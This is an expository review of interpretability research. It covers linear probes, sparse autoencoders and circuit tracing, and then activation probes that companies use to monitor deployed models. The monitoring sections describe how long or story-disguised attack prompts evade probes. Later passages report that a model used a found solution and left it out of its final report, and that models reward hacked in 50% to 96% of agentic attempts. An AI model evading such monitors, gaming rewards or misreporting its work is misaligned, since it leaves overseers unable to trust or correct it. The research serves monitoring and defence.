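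The probe scores also did not predict how accurately the models answered when Manek asked them directly whether prompts were tests. The smallest Llama had the highest probe score, but 51% of its usable answers were right. The smallest Gemma had a lower probe score and was right 77% of the time.

### Why concepts become directions

Yang and colleagues also offer a theory of how training produces abstract directions. They study a network without non-linear functions that learns about objects with two properties, shape and colour. Training can strengthen either a shape pattern, which is the same for red and blue objects, or an interaction pattern, in which the effect of shape reverses with colour. The interaction makes the shape direction differ between colours, just as association makes the truth direction differ between plain and negated statements.

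Let ν be the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape, measured separately in the inputs (ν*ₓ*) and in the outputs the network has to produce (ν*ᵧ*). At the end of training, the abstraction score is

α = (1 − √(ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ*)) / (1 + √(ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ*))

If the two patterns are equally strong in the inputs and the interaction is a quarter as strong in the outputs, α is 1/3. If the required outputs contain no interaction, α is 1, even when the inputs mix the two patterns thoroughly. A network therefore learns a general direction for a concept when the concept affects the right answer the same way in every context.

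The formula has no minimum network size and applies even to a network with two layers. However, Yang and colleagues find that deeper networks reach higher abstraction, which could help large language models because they usually have more layers. They also show that non-linear functions reduce abstraction, and that removing these functions from Gemma 4 made probes transfer better. The exact solutions apply to idealized networks with two concepts, so they explain why we should expect linear structure but don't predict how much a given language model will have.

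### Early, gradual and sudden

Grammar, parts of speech and the language of a text are among the concepts that probes can find even in small models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) probed 25 models on 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probes succeeded on 9 sets in the smallest model, the 14-million-parameter Pythia, on 63 in Qwen3 14B, and on at least 27 in every other model. Probes detect more constructions in larger models, but they can already detect some in models far smaller than GPT-2.

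Small models can also represent some surprisingly broad properties. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice. Even models with 0.5 billion parameters then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This evidence comes from behaviour, not probes, but harm in medicine could hardly have spread to other subjects unless the model represented something common to them.

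As models grow, probes gradually get better at decoding the truth of obscure facts, the location of places and the difficulty of problems. They also get better at decoding relations that a model has to work out from its prompt. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of family trees, metro maps and similar structures. Their probe maps each item's activation to a point. The distance between two points indicates how closely the items are related, and the direction indicates the type of relation. Across Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, scores rose with size for all five kinds of structure. On untrained copies, the probe stayed close to chance at every size, so greater width does not explain the rise.

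The clearest candidate for an ability that appears suddenly as models grow also involves information in the prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether a probe could tell which of several options in the prompt went with the item in question. In Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probe did little or no better than guessing. From 1 billion parameters upwards, its accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71 and improved little with size. The paper tested no models between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, so the change may be less abrupt than it looks. The polar probe's smooth rise in the same model family also suggests that the threshold may be specific to this task or measure.

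Coherent concepts are therefore not generally limited to large models. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that concepts are usually easier to read in larger models. There is also fair evidence that the truth direction in larger models applies to more kinds of text. These comparisons offer little support for Olah's idea that mid-sized models are especially confused, since none found a general dip followed by a recovery.

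It is unknown whether the trends continue beyond 72 billion parameters, the size of the largest model in these comparisons. When Wu and Wei fitted their curves to a family's smaller models, they predicted the next size's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 39 times as many as their largest model, but uses only 104 billion per token, so it is unclear which number to put into the formula. With the constants for Qwen2.5, the formula gives an error on truth of 0.054 for 104 billion parameters and 0.026 for 2.8 trillion.

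## Sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to production systems

A linear probe tests only for the concept it was trained on. To learn what else a model represents, a researcher would have to guess each concept and collect labelled texts for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of features from the model's activations, without labels, and researchers then work out what each feature means.

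### Writing an activation as a sum of features

The method assumes that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, and that the model has far more such directions than the activation has entries. An SAE is a network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

*fᵢ*(*x*) = max(0, *wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation. It multiplies each feature's direction *dᵢ* by that feature's activity and adds everything to a constant *b*:

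*x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*

Researchers call the full set of directions the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimize the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) ‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which drives most features to exactly zero on any given token. Without the factor ‖*dᵢ*‖, the length of the direction, training could reduce the penalty by pairing tiny activities with very long directions.

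Suppose a model's activations have only three entries, and an SAE has learned four features, each with a direction of length 1. All the SAE's constants are zero. A question about Paris produces the activation (3, 4, 2).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Activity on (3, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | max(0, −1) = 0 |
| City | (0, 1, 0) | (−1.5, 1, 0) | max(0, −0.5) = 0 |
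| Question | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Paris | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 |

The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), so Paris at 5 and Question at 2 reconstruct the activation exactly. France at 3, City at 4 and Question at 2 would also give (3, 4, 2). The total activity is 7 in the first description and 9 in the second, so with λ = 0.2 the penalties are 1.4 and 1.8. Training favours the description that uses Paris because its penalty is lower. The activation itself does not show whether the model represents Paris as a single concept or as a combination of "France" and "city".

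Because an SAE needs no labels, it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that a small language model had three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One feature responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. Few people would have built a probe for that property. However, an SAE may not learn a feature for the concept a researcher cares about.

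### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

The base64 features came from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Bricken's team at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied the SAE with 4,096 features in detail. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently pursued the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

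One of the features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team trained a second transformer from a different random start, its SAE learned a nearly identical feature. In the rating where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, the median feature scored 12.

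Bricken and colleagues then replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. This preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. They warned that each further improvement would probably take more features than the last.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, at a time when many people worried that it would not work on a large model. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

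Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in this model includes every feature in the largest dictionary. About 65% of them were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million.

About two weeks later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported an SAE with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gao and colleagues replaced the activity penalty with a rule that keeps the *k* most active features and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the penalty's side effect of making features weaker than they should be. In the Paris example, reducing the activities from 5 and 2 to 4.9 and 1.9 adds 0.02 to the reconstruction error but lowers the penalty by 0.04, so training moves toward the less accurate values. With this rule and other changes, only 7% of the features were dead.

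Gao's team also measured GPT-4's loss when its activations were replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. The loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The SAE was clearly missing information that GPT-4 uses to make predictions, though the increase doesn't mean GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities, because loss falls slowly as compute grows.

The same SAE scored 98.2% on the measure that produced the 79% figure. That measure compares using the SAE's reconstructions with setting the activations to zero, and zeroing the residual stream of a large model damages its predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The two figures therefore aren't evidence that the method works better on GPT-4 than on a one-layer model. Gao and colleagues found some evidence of the opposite. Within a series of models built like GPT-4, larger ones needed more features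 to reach the same reconstruction error.

### Features found in the larger models

Many of the one-layer model's features responded to a token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical writing, where the next word is likely to be "denominator" or "theorem". Claude 3 Sonnet had features for more abstract properties. One was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When Templeton and colleagues increased this feature's activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the result the code would have produced without the bug.

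Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers, even when a function did so only by calling another function. When the team turned this feature up, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and described the function as adding its inputs. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in languages including Chinese, Greek and Russian. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

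The contrast is real, because a one-layer model could hardly have determined what a chain of functions does. But these studies do not show how large a model has to be before such features appear. They include no models between the one-layer model and the production model, and their SAEs also used different kinds of activation and had dictionaries of very different sizes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the same passages in several languages and measured what proportion of the active features were the same. The proportion was more than twice as high as in a smaller model. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Haiku used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites, along with separate features for the language of the answer.

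This fits the finding that truth probes transfer between more kinds of text in larger models. Small models may still share some features across languages. The exact ratio is only a rough guide because it depends on the dictionary as well as the model. A larger dictionary can split one shared feature into a separate version for each language.

### Tracing a computation from feature to feature

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but does not explain how the model computed them. Lindsey's team therefore used a transcoder, a related network that predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input using sparse features. The transcoder can replace the layer because it imitates what the layer does. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues that transcoders are also better than SAEs for understanding a model.

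The team used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. This addresses a problem that Templeton's team had called fundamental, that training may smear a single feature across several layers. Circuit tracing with these features works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt. Replace its MLP layers with the transcoder's features, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the real activations.
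2. Keep every attention weight at the value it had on this prompt. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
3. Discard the contributions that hardly affect the answer, and group features with similar meanings.
4. Suppress or swap features in the original model to check that its answer changes as the resulting diagram predicts.

When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

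Lindsey's team reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were successes. Even a successful diagram leaves out the parts of the computation that fall into the error terms, and it takes the attention weights as given. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the key step is getting the name-mover heads to attend to "Mary" instead of "John". A diagram of that circuit would show that these heads copied "Mary", but not why they attended to that name.

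Still, a diagram of features puts a readable label on the information passed at each step, which Lieberum and colleagues lacked in Chinchilla.

### What a dictionary leaves out

The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations explained at least 65% of their variance. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise, but not all of it. In the experiment where Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers under harm pressure, the part of the activations that the features did not capture also interacted with the refusal feature.

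Rare concepts often have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton's team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. When they tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature if its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have an even chance of getting one.

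A model may represent a concept even if the sparse autoencoder has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, as is the failure of a probe trained on too few labels.

Common concepts have the opposite problem, because a single feature splits into several more specific ones as the dictionary grows. The table shows how many features for San Francisco the team found in each dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

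| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The model was the same each time, so it makes little sense to ask how many San Francisco features it has without specifying a dictionary. In the earlier example, an SAE with room for only three features would have described the activation as France, City and Question. With room for a fourth, it could add Paris and reduce the penalty without any change to the model.

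Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would converge on an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarize. If so, feature splitting is harmless, because researchers can choose the level of detail that suits them. But the sparsity penalty favors specific features for common combinations whether or not the model uses those combinations as units, so splitting alone is not evidence that the model itself uses the final set.

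Dictionary size complicates comparisons between small and large models. Within a single model, a larger dictionary splits features in the same way that Cammarata found in larger image networks. A large SAE trained on a large model will therefore find finer concepts than a small SAE trained on a small model, even if the two models represent the world in equal detail. Using the same dictionary size for both does not fully solve the problem, because Gao's results suggest that a dictionary of the same size would describe the larger model less accurately.

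### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

If an SAE's features are the concepts a model uses, they should help detect those concepts. A probe trained on a few meaningful features should need less data than one trained on thousands of raw activations, and should be less likely to learn an accidental pattern.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods used the raw activations. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they selected whichever method did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data, once with the SAE probes among the options and once without.

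With plenty of data, the selection picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples and made one class much rarer than the other, but SAE probes again did not improve the average score. When they mislabeled some training examples, the SAE probe did no better on average than ordinary logistic regression. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse.

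One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations because it was not active on the French phrase. Ordinary probes generally performed better under such changes, so the failure may come from the dictionary rather than from Gemma lacking a concept of a living room that spans languages.

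Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a small advantage on one dataset when they used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this change raised the share of tasks that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a comparable way to combine tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that they were repeatedly fooled by promising results for SAEs until they looked for a strong enough alternative.

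Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025 on a task with more practical importance, detecting prompts with harmful intent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on new datasets that included jailbreaks absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

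The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. These probes did significantly worse on the new prompts too, so the SAE had evidently discarded some of the information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have a concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn. Or it may have no such concept, in which case the SAE is working properly and the probe on the real activations succeeds by adding up many smaller clues. The experiment can't show which is right, since the probe's success is consistent with both. The team paused most of its work on improving SAEs but kept them as a tool.

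Single features often have exceptions that are hard to see from their labels. Even the Arabic script feature in the one-layer model missed the prefix "al-", because a separate feature covered it. A researcher using only the main feature to detect Arabic would miss these cases without knowing it, whereas a probe trained on examples of Arabic text would probably learn to use both features.

### Readable features from random networks

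Researchers usually judge an SAE by whether people or language models can explain its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs trained on untrained networks would also pass. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A Llama model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether examples of the feature's activity were marked correctly.

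In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of word embeddings, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. That version scored close to chance.

A typical feature in the random networks, however, was active on only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained networks covered a wider range, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. A feature for a single word is easy to explain and scores well, even in a random network that has learned nothing about that word. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already consists of many rarely occurring items, and that a random network may simply pass this structure along.

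The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models. In a similar check on their one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues had found the random version's features hard to interpret, except those for single tokens. The test therefore seems less informative in larger models, where researchers most want to use it.

Scores also rose with model size in the random networks. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the residual stream had entries, so dictionaries grew from about 33,000 features for the smallest Pythia to about 262,000 for the largest. Heap and colleagues suspect that features become more specific as the dictionary grows, and so easier to recognize from an explanation. Researchers who find more readable features in larger models would therefore need the same comparison with random weights before concluding that training gave those models clearer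 concepts.

These results are consistent with SAEs finding something real in trained models. Turning up the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet changed the model's behaviour as expected from the feature's description, and a readability score does not measure such effects.

### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, propose a reason why both SAEs and probes can fail on unfamiliar texts. When many concept directions overlap, a weighted sum of the activations may not recover a concept, even if each concept has its own direction. In their example, a model has a million concepts, 100 of which are active at once. In theory, a suitable non-linear method could recover the active concepts from about 920 activations, while a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical residual stream has around 4,000 activations, enough for the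 non-linear method but far too few for the linear one.

A probe can still do well if it learns which concepts usually occur together and corrects for them, but that correction may be wrong for a new combination. The researchers tested this with artificial data in which some pairs of concepts occurred together in training and other pairs appeared only in the test. An SAE has the same weakness because its encoder is fixed after training. In the Paris example, an activation of (3, 0, 0) is France alone at strength 3. The encoder correctly sets France to 3 but wrongly sets Paris to 1.8.

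An alternative is to keep the dictionary and search it separately for each activation to find the few features that best reconstruct that activation. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this with the true dictionary, they recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, the search fell short of this because many of the SAE's directions were substantially wrong. They conclude that the main problem is learning the dictionary. Older dictionary-learning methods did better on small problems but also failed when there were many concepts.

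On real activations from the 70-million-parameter Pythia, a search with a learned dictionary was the only method without labels that beat a probe on the raw activations. On Gemma 2 2B, the same search beat SAEs on all eight datasets tested. This suggests that better dictionaries could narrow the gap with probes. But the estimate of 20,000 activations applies to reading all million concepts at once, and a model could keep a few important ones easy to read. Google DeepMind's linear probes for harmful intent were nearly perfect and still worked on new jailbreaks.

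Bricken's team considered such search methods in 2023 and decided against them, partly because they might be "too strong". A search can take many steps to decompose an activation, while the next layer of the model is limited to something much like the SAE's simple encoder. The search might therefore recover information that the model cannot access. Powerful non-linear probes raise the same doubt, which only an intervention on the model can resolve.

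### Discovery and detection

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. They say an SAE is meant to reveal concepts that nobody has named yet, whereas a probe is for detecting a concept that someone has already named and labelled. Templeton and colleagues made much the same point before the negative results appeared. They noted that an SAE is expensive to train but then provides millions of directions, and that one or a few well-chosen prompts are often enough to find a relevant one. In an example of deception by Claude 3 Sonnet, they found an active feature for inner conflict, which they would not have thought to look for. They also argue that using an SAE would have avoided the mistaken assumption that Othello-GPT represents discs as black and white.

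They also compared SAE features with difference-of-means directions, and the features did better. They calculated each direction from the same handful of examples that had led them to a feature. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases steering along them did not have the expected effect. This does not contradict the later finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that SAE probes are no better when data is scarce, because that study measured classification, not steering or interpretability.

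The evidence partly supports the reply. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to quickly find accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, which they then removed. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to discover that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled. In another dataset, they found that text written by ChatGPT usually ended in a full stop, while human text often ended in a space. However, they could also make both discoveries with an ordinary probe by looking at the texts it scored highest. This method requires a labelled dataset, so it would not have found the base64 feature or the inner-conflict feature.

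Whether SAEs are worth training for discovery depends on how much they miss and what the alternatives are. Templeton's team expected that finding every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take far more computation than training the model had. Arora and colleagues found that neurons, which need no extra training, could match SAE features for tracing circuits. Newer tools try to describe activations directly in words.

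## Probes as monitors on large deployed models

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now run classifiers on the activations of their public models, for example to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These monitors work under harder conditions than the probes in most research, because users' inputs can be a million tokens long and almost all conversations are harmless.

### Why companies use probes

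A company could instead have a second language model read every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe needs far less computation because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

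Probes may also detect things that a model does not write down. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect activations.

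### From token scores to one verdict

A probe gives each token *t* a score, *sₜ* = *w* · *xₜ* + *b*, but a monitor needs one verdict on the whole text. Researchers call the step that combines the scores pooling. The simplest methods take the mean score or the highest one. Attention pooling learns a second direction, *q*, and takes a weighted average in which each token's weight is

exp(*q* · *xₜ*) / Σ exp(*q* · *xⱼ*)

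where the sum runs over all tokens *j* in the text. Another method averages the scores within every short window of consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

Suppose a harmful request contains ten consecutive tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. Suppose also that *q* · *x* is 3 for tokens that score 5 and 0 for the others, so attention gives each of the ten about 20 times the weight of any other token. The monitor flags a text if the pooled score is above zero.

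| Text | Mean | Attention | Highest score | Highest 10-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request in a 20-token message | 2.0 | 4.7 | 5 | 5 |
| The request in a million tokens of computer code | −1.0 | −1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 5 by accident | −1.0 | −0.9 | 5 | −0.4 |

Mean pooling and attention pooling both miss the request in the long text because the ordinary tokens outweigh it. Taking the highest score catches the request but also flags the harmless text. Only the windowed average gets all three right, though a long enough text could also contain a run of accidentally high scores.

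The threshold need not be zero. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimized a weighted average of the error rates on a separate set of prompts, with a weight of 50 for wrongly flagging ordinary prompts and 5 for missing attacks. Lowering the threshold was therefore worthwhile only if it caught at least ten more percentage points of the attacks for each extra percentage point of ordinary prompts it flagged. Cunningham and colleagues instead set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how many attacks got through.

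Training has a related difficulty because the labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations might begin identically and only one turn harmful. If the probe had to predict the final label at every token, training would push it toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared, harmless beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and weighting each position's error in proportion to the exponential of that average. The positions with the highest average scores for harm then dominate training, and the beginning has little effect. Probes trained without either change miss more attacks.

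### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The first examples were too easy to classify from telltale words, so the researchers varied the tone, length and language, and removed examples that a simple word-based classifier could label too easily.

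The probes were tested on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters used to judge the text. The probes used roughly a millionth of the computation.

At a threshold that flagged 1% of the low-stakes conversations, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a company needs. Training the probe on as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used improved the results significantly.

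In handwritten tests, the probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". Dangerous requests sometimes scored lower when they came with jokes or followed harmless requests. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may partly reflect GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. McKenzie and colleagues found substantial agreement between those labels and their own, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

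### Attacks hidden in long inputs

Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Detection is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, a student with no plans to carry out an attack might ask how hackers exploited a vulnerability in the 2017 Equifax breach.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on long ones. They made the long test prompts by adding code from public repositories to short requests until the text approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they asked to classify the same prompts.

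| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to highest scores after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
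| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two probes would have seemed adequate if the researchers had tested them only on short prompts. The activations of the long prompts evidently still contained the information, because changing the pooling recovered it. Training directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations for so much text do not fit in the training chips' memory.

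The windowed attention probe still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for the plain linear probe. Better pooling had therefore helped far less with disguised requests than with long ones. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now running on public versions of Gemini, but they do not consider the problem of deliberate evasion solved.

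### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct.

In general, if a share π of conversations is harmful, the probe catches a share *r* of those, and it flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the proportion of alarms that are right is

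π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Half of the conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' test data were high-stakes. With that mix, 98% of their best probe's alarms would be correct at a 1% false-alarm rate. If only one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, 0.4% of its alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

A company could not reasonably block users on this evidence, but it could have a slower, more accurate model read the flagged conversations. The table continues the example with a second model that confirms 95% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones.

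| Conversations, per million | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second model | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second model reads only about 1% of the traffic. How much it helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the probe. If a discussion of computer security causes a false alarm in the probe, it might cause one in the second model too. If the second model confirmed 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, only about 8% of the final alarms would be right.

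Anthropic uses this arrangement. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is meant to detect assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the combined score of the two would have led to a refusal in 0.05% of cases. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that used a language model to check everything.

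The researchers also paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours, the attackers found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to bypass, but it does not measure how many refusals would have been justified. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every one, four out of five refusals would still be mistakes.

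In Google's version, the probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the cases in between. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, this combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. McKenzie and colleagues also sent uncertain cases to a second model, defining them as those with scores closest to the median. This definition works when half of the conversations are high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, the median conversation is harmless, so a company would have to choose the uncertain range differently.

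### Probes in system cards

Companies often describe their monitors in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, describes a probe that screens all of Fable's traffic for harmful cybersecurity requests. A separate language model examines the conversations the probe flags. On most interfaces, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests the system blocks.

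The system flagged 407 of 410 attempts on a test of whether models can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It did so after an average of 27 turns, so the model had usually done some work by then. Every attempt was a cybersecurity task, so the result doesn't show how often the system interrupts harmless work.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company introduced similar monitors with GPT-5.6, using activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse. They are one layer of protection, alongside refusal training, other classifiers and later investigation of misuse. OpenAI does not give a separate accuracy figure for them there, so readers cannot tell how much they contribute.

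Anthropic also uses probes to look for bad behaviour by the model itself. During most of Mythos 5's assistant training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript for properties such as dishonesty and reward hacking. Claude models grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but never used the probe scores directly as a training signal.

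A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 found the finished solution to a programming task in the project's history and used it without mentioning this in its final report. The probe was useful for choosing transcripts for people to read, but its name was a poor guide to what had happened. Anthropic describes cases like this instead of giving error rates for the probes, so we know that the probes can find problems but not how many they miss.

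### Reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it earns the reward for a task without doing what the designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined three capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of agentic tasks. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the tasks. The examples range from copying a memorized solution to reasoning about hidden tests, so some of these attempts were more serious than others.

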